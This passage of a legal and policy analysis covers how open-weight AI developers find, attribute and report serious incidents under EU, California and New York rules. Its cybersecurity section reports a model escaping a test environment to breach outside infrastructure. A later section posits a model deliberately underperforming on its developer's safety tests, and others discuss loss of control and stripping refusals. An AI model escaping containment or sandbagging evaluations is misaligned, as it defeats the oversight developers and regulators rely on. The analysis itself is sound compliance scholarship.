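Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how they use the agreement. It could help a developer if another member is already tracking an attacker who is using that developer's model, but a small open-weight developer outside the forum may not be told.

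### Incident databases and the press

Under Measure 9.1, signatories are to review incident databases. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, which Rao and colleagues list under the Partnership on AI, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor uses a machine learning model to find news reports about AI incidents and compile information on their effects. According to Bommasani and colleagues, it relies mostly on the press.

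These databases are easy to search and cover events anywhere in the world, including some that nobody would think to report to the developer. But an incident that reaches a database through the press can appear there only after a journalist has heard of it and published a story about it. A developer that reads the news and then searches the OECD's monitor may read much of the same material twice, and will probably miss any event that the press didn't cover.

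News stories tend to name the product rather than the model. An article about a chatbot that gave a patient dangerous advice may name the clinic and the company that sold the chatbot, but not the model it used. A developer therefore has to search for its own name, products built on its model, and popular derivatives, though it will not know all of these products and derivatives. Each incident database also has its own criteria for what counts as an incident, so a search that finds nothing in one may find something in another.

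Some harms never reach the news, so a press search is a poor way to find them. Suppose a clinic's compressed copy of a model slightly overstates the dose of a common medicine. Hundreds of patients might feel unwell without any single case looking unusual to a doctor or a journalist. Rao and colleagues cite research on harm that is spread across thousands of people and may be impossible to see in any one of them. The clinic's own records might reveal the pattern if someone compares them before and after the clinic began using the model.

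### Outside researchers

Researchers often find flaws that developers have missed. Bommasani and colleagues describe how companies' terms of service can prohibit safety research, so researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for legal protection for independent evaluators. Researchers who have downloaded a model's weights cannot lose access to them, so they can test the model as thoroughly as they like, although a restrictive licence may still make them worry about a lawsuit.

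People who test a model whose weights are public do not have to tell the developer what they find. They may publish their findings first, or never publish them. A developer can improve its chances of hearing from them by naming a contact, promising a reply and stating that it will not sue people who test the model in good faith.

Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice* commits signatories to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable model versions, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. Publishing the weights is one way to provide this access, but it may not be enough, because evaluators must also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, which the developer may have kept private.

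Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not threatening anyone with their findings. Evaluators must follow the developer's disclosure procedure, but the developer cannot use it to delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in unusual cases. Before publication, the developer of a hosted model can repair the fault, while the developer of a published model can prepare a new version and warn the companies it knows about.

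Researchers do not always know whom to tell. In 2025 work on flaw disclosure, cited by Rao and colleagues, Longpre and other researchers note that there is no central body to receive reports and no infrastructure for responding collectively to serious flaws. The problem is greater when several models share a flaw. Bommasani and colleagues note that a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. A researcher who tells only one developer may therefore leave the rest unaware, so an open-weight developer should also read research on other companies' models, especially those that share an ancestor with its own.

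As with bug bounties, researchers mostly find flaws rather than incidents. These findings are still useful because a developer that knows about a flaw can look for harm it may have caused. The flaw may explain an old complaint that made no sense at the time.

### Whether the duty rewards not looking

Looking for incidents costs money and may oblige the developer to report something embarrassing. California's time limit starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the Code's starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. A developer that does not look is less likely to discover anything, so it may save the cost of both searching and reporting.

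An invented example illustrates how strong the temptation not to search could be. Suppose that a year of searching costs €1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a reportable incident, and that reporting it would cost the developer €20 million in lawsuits and lost business. The expected cost of searching is €1 million plus 10% of €20 million, or €3 million. Suppose also that if the developer doesn't search, any such incident has a 30% chance of becoming public anyway, at the same cost of €20 million. The expected cost of not searching is then 10% of 30% of €20 million, or €600,000, which is €2.4 million less than the expected cost of searching.

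A developer gains less from finding a fault early when the model's weights are public, because it can do less to prevent further harm. The burden of reporting is about the same either way.

In the EU, Article 55 makes tracking serious incidents a duty in its own right, so a provider that makes no effort to find them is in breach even if nobody ever shows that one occurred. In the example, a fine that applied only when an undisclosed incident came to light would have to be €80 million to remove the saving, because that happens only 3% of the time. A fine for failing to monitor would have to be only €12 million if the AI Office had a 20% chance each year of checking the developer and finding no monitoring.

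The AI Office can make such a check without waiting for an accident. The *Code of Practice* requires signatories to keep track of the processes and main decisions in their risk management, show them to the office on request, and keep what they gather about serious incidents for at least five years. But signatories have promised to do very little. A developer that searches two databases once a year and has a form on its website has arguably met, on paper, both firm commitments in Measure 9.1.

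California and New York have less of an answer, because they hold a large developer only to a method that it chose itself.

Not knowing about an incident is riskier for a developer when other people can report it. California's reporting system lets members of the public report confidentially, according to Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A former employee could use it, and the developer might then learn of the incident from the state. Bommasani and colleagues favour this combination of compulsory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users. It works less well for models whose weights are public, because many of the people affected do not know which model harmed them.

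The other approach is to make reporting less risky for developers. Bommasani and colleagues point to aviation, where NASA runs a confidential reporting system for safety incidents and another system offers limited immunity from enforcement to encourage voluntary reports. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer from penalties for what its report reveals about its own monitoring, while leaving victims free to sue over the harm. If the immunity were too broad, a careless developer could escape the consequences of an incident by reporting it. Requiring reports does not solve the problem on its own either, because compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as Bommasani and colleagues note of bad reactions to vaccines.

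The objection therefore applies most strongly to the American laws, and less strongly to the EU's. A regulator can weaken it considerably by asking for search records, which a developer that searched can produce even if it found nothing. The records would show which sources the developer checked, in which languages, under which model and product names, on what dates, and what it did with each lead.

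## How to establish which model was involved

A complaint or news story about a possible incident rarely includes a verified model name, so the developer has to find out whether its model was involved and, if so, which version. The table lists five kinds of evidence, from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What the investigator needs | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | The file, or a hash from whoever holds it | The file is an exact copy of a release |
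| Comparison of weights | The weights of the suspect model and of its possible parents | The model descends from a particular parent |
| Planted fingerprint | The ability to query the model, and the developer's secret | The model descends from the marked release |
| Text watermark | The text, and usually the developer's private detector | The marked release or a descendant probably wrote the text |
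| Circumstantial evidence | Logs, scripts, web pages or statements | Somebody recorded or claimed that the model was in use |

### Exact copies

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Anyone who hashes the same file gets the same string, and changing a single weight produces a different one. If the hash of a hospital's file matches one on the developer's list of hashes for released files, the hospital has an exact copy of a released file. With a modern hash function, the chance of an accidental match is negligible. An inference provider can compute the hash and send only the string, though the developer then has to trust that the provider hashed the right file.

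A hash that doesn't match proves much less than one that does, because compressing a model or converting it to another format changes the hash even if the model behaves almost the same way. The developer can list the hashes of its official compressed versions, but volunteers publish many others, and outsiders can rarely reproduce those.

Identifying a file also does not establish which model produced a particular answer. If a provider switched models on Tuesday, a hash taken on Friday does not show which model answered a customer on Monday. A server log that recorded the hash with each request would show this.

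### Comparing weights

When the hash doesn't identify the model, an investigator who has the suspect model's weights can compare them with those of possible parent models. Training from scratch starts from random numbers, so two independently trained models have unrelated weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights remain similar to its parent's. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

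*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that combines this measure with three others. It reads samples of 100 to 300 MB instead of downloading a whole model of about 15 GB. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. In the main test, the tool picked the right parent for all 13 models whose ancestry their makers had documented, and made no false match in 107 comparisons between unrelated models.

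The tool can also miss a real parent. It reported no match for SOLAR, a model whose makers had extended it from 32 layers to 48. Bin Adil and Aamir expected this and left SOLAR out of the score, but an investigator will not know such a model's history in advance.

Other tests support the general approach. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and identified every related pair. Its main tests are valid regardless of the models' training data, provided its assumptions about their architecture and training hold. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that some older methods largely measure how similar the models' training text was, which is a serious weakness when many developers train on the same web pages.

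A similarity score is hard to interpret without scores from unrelated models for comparison. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, using the method in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), which measures how widely certain weights vary in each layer. The two models' patterns had a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, and people argued over the figure for days before anyone compared it with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of unrelated pairs, according to Bin Adil and Aamir.

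Their tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model, which helps when a fault may have come from one of several parents. The maker of Monarch-7B had published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, and the tool estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. But it can assign shares only to the candidates it is given. For another model, whose true parent was missing from the list, the tool assigned 44% to a grandparent.

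Weight comparison cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs. In an experiment in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), distillation made a student model agree more with its teacher, but their ancestry score was only about 0.002. A distilled model may have learned a fault from its teacher even though its weights were not derived from the teacher's.

### Secret questions

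If the model runs on someone else's server, the investigator may only be able to send it questions. A developer can prepare for this by planting a fingerprint before release, which is a set of questions, known only to the developer, that the model answers in an unusual way.

In *From Bits to Beliefs*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) edit a model so that it switches its answer to about half of 192 ordinary questions, each of which has two acceptable answers. A secret key turns each answer into a 0 or a 1, and together the answers spell 24 bytes. Eight bytes identify the owner, and the other sixteen allow an error-correcting code to repair up to eight wrong bytes or sixteen missing ones. An unmarked copy of the same model would still give the original answers to the roughly 96 switched questions, which would make nearly all 24 bytes wrong.

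Hong and colleagues tested this on three models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They recovered the identity every time, before and after fine-tuning on each of three public datasets, and no unmarked base model passed the test. The identity also survived compression and merging.

An older design did much worse in the same comparison. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) had reported that its fingerprint persisted through extensive fine-tuning, but Hong and colleagues found that on two of the three newer models, detection fell from 100% to zero after fine-tuning on any of the datasets. The new design could also fail on later models, so a developer should test it on its own model, which may be far larger than 8 billion weights.

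Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, plant many separate question-and-answer pairs instead. Of 1,024 pairs in an 8-billion-weight Llama model, 77% survived ordinary fine-tuning. With 8,192 pairs, over 60% survived. They also derive a limit on false matches. If the investigator asks M questions and requires m matches, and an unrelated model matches each by chance at most once in k, the probability of a false match is at most

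exp(−2(m − M/k)² / M).

In their experiments, k was 3. Suppose a developer asks 100 of its 1,024 questions and requires 60 matches. A fine-tuned descendant would give about 77 matches, while an unrelated model would give at most 33 on average. Under the formula, the chance of a false match is below one in a million. The developer could run about ten such tests, because Nasery and colleagues assume that a question can't be reused once the people running the model have seen it.

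A developer that planted no identifying marker in its model can still compare the model's ordinary answers with the suspect's. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends random prompts to the suspect model and a candidate parent, compares the first token of each reply, and checks whether the suspect agrees with that parent more often than with unrelated models. The comparison with unrelated models is needed because they also agree to some extent, since they share public knowledge (*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, 2026). Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the matches reported by the provenance test were correct, and it found 80 to 90% of the true ones. Because up to one reported match in ten was wrong, a match is a good lead but needs supporting evidence.

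Every descendant of a model inherits the same planted fingerprint, so a match after an incident shows that the suspect model belongs to the developer's family of models, but not which derivative it is.

Only the developer knows the questions, and after an incident it may not want to find a match. In Hong and colleagues' scheme, the developer registers a hash of the secret with a timestamping service before release. An authority that obtained the secret could check it against that hash and run the test itself.

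### Marks in the text

Sometimes the only evidence is a piece of text, such as a phishing email. A watermark in the text can help identify the model that wrote it. The watermark is a slight statistical preference for certain words, too weak for a reader to notice but strong enough for a detector to find in a longer passage. The company behind a hosted model can add it while the model writes. Users of an open-weight model can skip that step, so the developer has to build the preference into the weights.

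Fine-tuning weakened early versions of these watermarks. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested five on a 7-billion-weight model and found that none lasted. With the detector set to flag 5% of unmarked text by mistake, detection of one watermark fell from 99% to 35% after 500 steps of fine-tuning on general web text. Compression had almost no effect.

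Two newer designs do better. One, *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), trains the model and its detector together, so that the detector looks for the pattern the model actually learned. In tests on passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), the detector, set for 1% false positives, found 92% of the marked passages. The measured false-positive rate was 1.06% on human writing and 1.28% on text from the unmarked version of the same model. Fine-tuning on mathematics reduced detection to 43% after 300 steps and 17% after 1,500.

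*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) marks a model by editing only its last layer. The detector measures how much more likely a passage is under the marked model than under the original. At a 1% false positive rate, it found over 99% of passages of the same length before fine-tuning. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, it still found all the news-style passages but only 70% of the answers to instructions. The 70% figure matters more here, because incidents usually involve a model answering someone. The detector also needs the original weights, which the developer must keep private, so the method does not work for a model already published without the mark.

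Even a faint watermark can be useful when there is plenty of text. Suppose investigators have 500 emails from one phishing campaign, and fine-tuning has reduced the detection rate to 17%. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 85 emails if the marked model's descendant wrote them all, and about 5 if it wrote none. With a single email, a negative result would mean almost nothing. This comparison assumes that the false-positive rate holds for phishing emails, and investigators should check that by running the detector on emails from other sources.

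People can remove both fingerprints and watermarks. Tse and colleagues warn that this complicates attribution after an incident. A model may therefore have been involved even if investigators find no mark, especially if someone had a reason to hide its origin. A mark also does not show who was responsible, since anyone can download the marked model.

### Logs, names and claims

Circumstantial evidence is the easiest to get wrong or fake. A seller may claim to have trained a model that it downloaded, and a script may contain the name of a model that its author tried once and abandoned. Asking the model for its name is also unreliable, because its training data may include text written by another model. On Hugging Face, the field for a model's parent is optional and nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a study in which over 60% of the models there had no documented parent.

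Logs are still essential, because the technical tests cannot show who used a model or when. A weight comparison may prove that a clinic's model descends from a particular release, but only the clinic's records can show that the model was answering patients on the day of the incident.

### False matches

An investigator who doesn't know the parent has to test many candidates. Suppose a test wrongly matches unrelated models 1% of the time, and the investigator runs it against 200 candidates, none of which is the real parent. The test will produce two false matches on average (200 × 0.01). If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. An investigator who stopped at the first match would probably blame a developer that had nothing to do with the incident.

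Nikolić and colleagues point out that the risk of a false match grows with the number of candidates unless the test becomes stricter. To keep the chance of any false match below 5% across 200 candidates, each comparison would need a false-match rate of at most 0.025%. Their method picks the candidate most similar to the suspect, then accepts it only if it is more similar than every other candidate and every unrelated model by a statistically significant margin.

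Small trials cannot show that a test is that accurate. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports no false matches in 100 control trials on each of three base models, but still assumes the true rate is above zero. At 95% confidence, 100 trials without a false match are compatible with a true rate of almost 3%, or about six false matches among 200 candidates. Bin Adil and Aamir's 107 comparisons, which also produced no false matches, leave nearly as much uncertainty.

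### Whether the model caused the harm

Identifying the model does not settle what went wrong. The fault may lie in the release, in a later modification, in the software around the model or in what the user did. These questions help to separate them:

- Would the unmodified release have produced the same output from the same input and settings?
- If not, did fine-tuning, merging or compression introduce the fault? Do derivatives that other people made from the same release share it?
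- What did the surrounding software add or leave out? It may have supplied a false document or a badly written system prompt, or lacked a filter that the developer recommended.
- What did the user ask for? Did they supply false information, work to get round a refusal or ignore a warning?

The best way to answer them is to rebuild the product one part at a time. Models choose their words partly at random, so the investigator has to repeat each test many times. Suppose a clinic's chatbot has told a patient to take too much of a medicine, and an investigator puts the patient's question to four versions, 200 times each:

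| Version | Answers with too high a dose |
|---|---|
| Unmodified release | 2 of 200 |
| Fine-tuned model before compression | 3 of 200 |
| Fine-tuned model after compression | 30 of 200 |
| Compressed model inside the clinic's software | 32 of 200 |

Compression is clearly the main cause. The differences between the first two versions and between the last two are small enough to be due to chance. But even the release gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, so the patient might have received one from an unmodified copy.

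If an investigator can't get the modified model or the original conversation, testing the release can show that it is capable of the fault, but not that it caused this incident. The release becomes a more likely source if several unrelated modifiers report the same fault. A high similarity score does little to identify the cause, because even a small change in weights can alter how a model behaves. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool misclassified one fine-tuned model as a compressed copy because its weights had barely changed.

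The comparison is hardest to interpret when someone has deliberately removed a model's refusals. Suppose the release refuses to write malware and the modified version writes it. The unmodified release would not have produced the output, but it may have supplied nearly all the ability. The investigator can check whether the fine-tuning data contained any malware, and whether the same fine-tuning gives a weaker model the same ability. If neither is true, the ability came from the release, and the modification removed the refusals that kept it from being used. Both then contributed to the harm, and whether the developer's share is enough to require a report depends on the legal test.

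## Deciding whether an event must be reported

Once a developer connects its model to an event, it has to compare the event with two legal definitions. The EU's is broad enough that a single death can meet it. California and New York share a much narrower definition, written mainly for catastrophes, and parts of it are hard to apply to a model that anyone can download.

### The harms in the EU definition

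Article 3(49) of the AI Act lists the harms that make an incident serious. An AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving it, counts if it leads to any of these, whether directly or indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
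- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, but Article 55 applies to providers of models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the definition's list of harms to any incident or malfunctioning of a general-purpose model. Under this reading, a developer that publishes only weights can have a serious incident to report, even if it has released no system. A court could disagree, but it would have to explain what Article 55 requires model providers to report. The Act's preamble also supports the Commission's reading. *Recital 115*, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, describes the duty as arising when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident".

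The most detailed explanation of each harm is in the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, the reporting duty for high-risk systems. The draft expressly excludes general-purpose models, so developers of those models can use it only as an analogy. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it.

The European Commission counts life-threatening illness, impairment of a bodily function, a stay in hospital, and medical treatment needed to prevent such an illness or impairment as reportable harm to health. It also counts psychological illness that keeps someone from significant daily activities. The *Code of Practice* also covers mental and physical harm. Delusions that worsen until a user can no longer work would qualify, but being upset for an evening would not.

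A disruption of infrastructure has to be both serious and irreversible to require a report. The draft's examples of irreversible damage include a power substation that would take years to replace and patient records that nobody can restore. If an attack stops a water company's pumps for two days and engineers then restart them undamaged, the disruption may be serious but is probably not irreversible. If this is still unclear when the report is due, the draft recommends filing an initial report anyway.

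The part of the definition on fundamental rights does not include the word "serious", but the European Commission interprets it as covering only breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. A lawyer could object that the legislators used "serious" for the other harms but not here, and that the Code repeats the wording without adding a requirement of scale. On that reading, a single unlawful rejection by a hiring tool would be reportable. The Commission enforces the duty, so its narrower reading is the better guide for now, but a developer that finds a pattern of such rejections should report it.

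The draft treats damage to property as serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The damage should also exceed 5% of the purchase price, or €1,000 for a €20,000 car. Other factors include whether the damage is permanent and how it affects people's livelihoods. These criteria work for a car or a warehouse but are difficult to apply to money stolen from a bank account. For environmental damage, the factors are the environment's condition beforehand and the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage.

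### Cybersecurity breaches

The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights by a person or by the model itself. Copying weights that are already public is not theft, and the Code's commitments on protecting weights end when the developer makes them available for download. A developer of open-weight models may still have to report the theft of an unreleased model, or of a private version with fewer safeguards.

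It is less clear whether the addition covers criminals using a downloaded copy to break into someone else's network. The Commission's guidelines refer to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which could cover only attacks on the developer's own model and servers. But under the *Code of Practice*, a signatory has to report if its model's involvement led to a serious breach, and the Code does not limit this to the signatory's own systems. The broader reading fits the Code's wording better, and a developer that has signed the Code should follow that reading.

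In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI disclosed the breach to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a test and affects real systems. A developer cannot rely on this exemption for a model it has already published, but the uncertainty could matter for a successor it is still testing.

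### "Directly or indirectly" led to harm

Under the draft guidance, an incident or malfunction causes a harm if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without it. A model can cause harm indirectly, through a person who relies on it. In one of the draft's examples, a system misreads a medical image, leading a doctor to make the wrong diagnosis, and the patient suffers.

The words "in its concrete form" mean that the test concerns the harm that actually happened. This matters for open-weight models because a developer may argue that a criminal could have downloaded a rival's model and done the same thing. If the developer's model wrote the message that deceived a particular victim, the availability of similar models does not remove the causal link.

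The draft counts harm as caused by a system only if it results from the system's intended use or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It excludes harm from wrong and unexpected use. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so whether harm counts depends mostly on what misuse the developer could foresee. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card, for example, warned that attackers could fine-tune away the model's refusals. A developer that has given such a warning could hardly call that misuse unexpected.

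It is harder to decide whether an "incident or malfunctioning" has occurred when a model does exactly what a criminal wants. The Act does not define "incident", but the European Commission describes one in its draft as an unplanned deviation in performance. A model that writes a persuasive phishing email on request has not deviated in this sense, so much deliberate misuse would fall outside the Commission's description.

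But the draft also cites the OECD's definition, under which the use of an AI system is enough if it results in harm. The preamble's reference to the "use of the model" and the Code's test of whether the model's involvement led to the harm also support this broader view. It is more convincing for general-purpose models, because misuse is one of the main reasons for regulating them. A developer could still defend the narrower view in good faith until the Commission or a court decides the question.

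### How much suspicion is enough

A signatory to the Code must report an event if it establishes, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model led to the harm. The Code does not set a percentage for reasonable likelihood.

Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that a clinic's chatbot used the developer's model, and 60% likely that, if it did, the model's answer caused a patient's injury. The chance that the developer's model caused the injury is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The draft guidance appears to equate "reasonably likely" with "more probable than not" when it explains causation, and 42% would fall short of that. But the Code treats suspicion as an alternative to establishing the cause, and a developer can reasonably suspect something that is slightly less likely than not.

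The lower standard is safer to follow because one purpose of reporting is early warning and, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The suspicion still needs some evidence about the particular event and model.

In the United States, California's duty to report begins when the developer discovers the incident. In New York, the developer only needs to know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, which makes it harder to put off a decision while waiting for certainty.

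### The four categories in California and New York

The definitions of a critical safety incident in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of California's law, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* have the same four categories:

- unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration (theft) of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
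- harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception by a model is the only type of incident that a developer may have to report even if nobody has been harmed. It does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

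### When a modification is unauthorized

A developer that publishes a model's weights authorizes everyone to have them and, under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, to change them. If someone fine-tunes such a model to remove its refusals and a person is injured as a result, it is hard to call the modification unauthorized, even if the modifier had bad intentions.

Suppose a licence forbids removing the model's safeguards, but someone removes them and a person dies as a result. Under a literal reading of the reporting rule, this is an unauthorized modification that resulted in death, so the developer must report it. The argument for reporting is weaker if the licence permits any modification but forbids using the model for fraud, because the modifier had permission to change the weights and only the later use broke the licence.

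Lawyers could also read "unauthorized" as meaning a security breach, not a breach of licence. The category groups modification with unauthorized access and exfiltration, both of which intruders do. Elsewhere, California's law requires large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", again in the context of cybersecurity. That provision also supports the opposite reading, because the Legislature limited it to unreleased weights but put no such limit in the definition of an incident.

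The security reading seems somewhat better, because the literal reading would penalize caution. A developer that forbids dangerous changes would have to report deaths that a developer with a permissive licence could ignore. But the text could still be read literally, so it is prudent to report a death that follows a modification the licence clearly forbids.

Under either reading, the category covers tampering with the official release. If an intruder breaks into the developer's account on a hosting platform and replaces the weights with an altered file, the change is unauthorized, whatever the licence allows. The developer would have to report any death or bodily injury that resulted.

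### Losing control that the developer never had

Neither state defines "loss of control". If it means control by the developer, the category may never apply to a downloaded copy, because the developer never controlled that copy. It would go too far to say that the developer lost control of the model by publishing it, so that any later injury caused by a copy would count. Both laws treat making a model available for others to copy and modify as an ordinary form of deployment, and nothing suggests that the legislatures regarded every open release as a loss of control.

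A better reading includes control by whoever is running the model. Both laws define catastrophic risk to include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Suppose a factory uses a downloaded model to operate machinery, the model ignores a command to stop, and a worker is injured. The factory has lost control of the model, and the developer should report the incident if it learns of it. If a person instead tells the model to cause the injury and it obeys, that person was in control of the model.

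A lawyer for the developer could reply that the definition of an incident does not mention users, and that the legislatures would have included them if they had meant to. The reply has some force, but under that reading a model could escape its operator and injure someone, and no one would have to report it, only because the operator had downloaded the model.

### Deceiving a developer that is not watching

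The deception category is narrower. It covers only deception against the developer that is intended to subvert the developer's own controls or monitoring. A downloaded copy that deceives its user or an inference provider does not qualify. The EU's Code defines deception more broadly, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, but it uses the term in assessing risk, not as a separate kind of serious incident.

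The category can still apply to a published model. The developer may run the model on its own hosted service or use it internally, and monitor it in both places. A developer might also learn after release that the model had deceived it beforehand. Suppose the model deliberately did badly on the developer's tests of biological knowledge, and the developer published it because the results looked safe. Outside researchers later examine the weights and find the hidden ability. The model deceived the developer, and the tests were not designed to provoke deception. If the hidden ability materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer probably has to report the deception, even though nobody has been harmed.

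A developer that uses a safety test to decide whether to release a model is using the test as a control, though a lawyer could argue that a test is not a "control" or a form of "monitoring". If a person fine-tunes a model to remove the refusals built into its weights, the model has deceived neither that person nor the developer. This is true even if, as one could argue, those refusals are controls that remain with every copy.

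### When harm is catastrophic

California and New York define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its deployment of one, will materially contribute to very large harm. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It also has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

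- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Weapons assistance counts even if a person directs every step, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful oversight. An attack that causes $2 billion in damage would therefore not qualify if a criminal approved each of the model's actions. It is less clear whether an attack qualifies if a criminal picks the target and then leaves the model to work alone for three days, because choosing the target is human involvement but not obviously oversight of what the model did afterwards.

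Lawyers could also disagree about a smaller disaster. Suppose a model gives expert help with a nerve agent, and the attack kills twelve people. Some might say a catastrophic risk has materialized, because the model gave the kind of help the law describes and people died. Others might say the threshold of more than 50 people is part of the definition, so the risk materializes only when the harm is that large. The second reading follows the text more closely, but a developer would be unwise to rely on it after a chemical attack.

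California law defines property as tangible or intangible, so money counts as property. In New York, a fall in share value does not count as damage. A $3 billion fall in a company's market value after an attack would therefore not reach New York's threshold by itself.

Both laws exclude risks from three sources, including the lawful activity of the federal government, which rarely matters here. They also exclude risks from information that the model outputs, if the public can get it in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer could use this second exclusion if its model merely repeated a chemistry textbook, but not if the only other source were a rival's open-weight model, because that is also a foundation model.

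The exclusion is harder to apply when a model combines facts from many sources. Each step in making a weapon might appear in some paper, while the model puts the steps in order, fills the gaps and explains why the user's last attempt failed. The stronger argument is that the exclusion does not apply, because no public source contained the information in a substantially similar form, and finding and combining information is much of what makes an expert useful. A lawyer could still argue that the information was all public.

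The remaining exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to that harm. If an attacker's program did all the damage and the model only translated its menus, the developer need not report. Neither law defines a material contribution, so for a derivative, the decision will depend largely on whether the developer's tests show that the harmful ability came from the original weights or from the modification.

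### Four cases

In these cases, the original model took 3×10^26 operations to train, the EU duties apply in full, and New York's law is in effect.

| Case | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A suicide after conversations with a locally run companion | Report if there is reasonable suspicion that the conversations contributed | Probably no report |
| A fraud ring using a derivative | Arguable, and stronger if victims lose their savings | No report on these facts |
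| A near miss involving a chemical weapon | No mandatory report | No mandatory report |
| A derivative with its safeguards removed and no known harm | No report | No report |

Suppose a man uses a companion app on his own laptop, built on a compressed copy of the model, and dies by suicide. His family send his conversations with it to the developer. If the conversations show the model encouraging him or discussing methods, the developer has good reason to suspect that the model indirectly led to his death, and should report to the AI Office. This holds even if he had other reasons, because the EU test does not require the model to be the only cause. If the conversations were about football and recipes, their timing alone would not justify a suspicion. The case is hardest if he told the model about his despair and it replied kindly but never suggested getting help. A lawyer could argue that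 the model made no difference, or that a better answer might have saved him.

One death is far below the catastrophic threshold. It is also hard to call this a loss of control, since the man could close the app at any time. The case for a report in California and New York would be strongest if the app's maker had removed the model's protections against self-harm and the licence forbade that. The developer would then have to report if "unauthorized" is read literally.

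In the second case, a fraud ring fine-tunes the model to imitate bank staff and steals an average of $8,000 from each of 3,000 people. The total, $24 million, is 2.4% of the American threshold of $1 billion. The ring would need more than 125,000 victims to pass that threshold, and a court might treat each theft as a separate incident. Even if the losses were large enough, the conduct would probably fall outside the definition because the ring supervises the model.

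In the EU, a developer could argue that the model did not malfunction and that stolen money is not "harm to property", which the draft guidance treats mostly as physical damage. Someone arguing for reporting would point to the effect on the victims' livelihoods, which the draft does include. If the ring also used stolen personal data, there may be a large-scale breach of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The argument for reporting is stronger when thousands of people have lost their savings than when a few have lost €50. The ring changed the model only slightly, so the original developer probably remains responsible for reporting.

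In the third case, police arrest a man who has bought chemicals and used a derivative of the model to plan a nerve agent. He has made nothing and nobody is hurt. The *Code of Practice* defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss is not itself a serious incident, but signatories include data on near misses in a report if they are connected to one. This case would be a serious incident if the man had poisoned himself and gone to hospital, because the definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to any person, including the one misusing the model.

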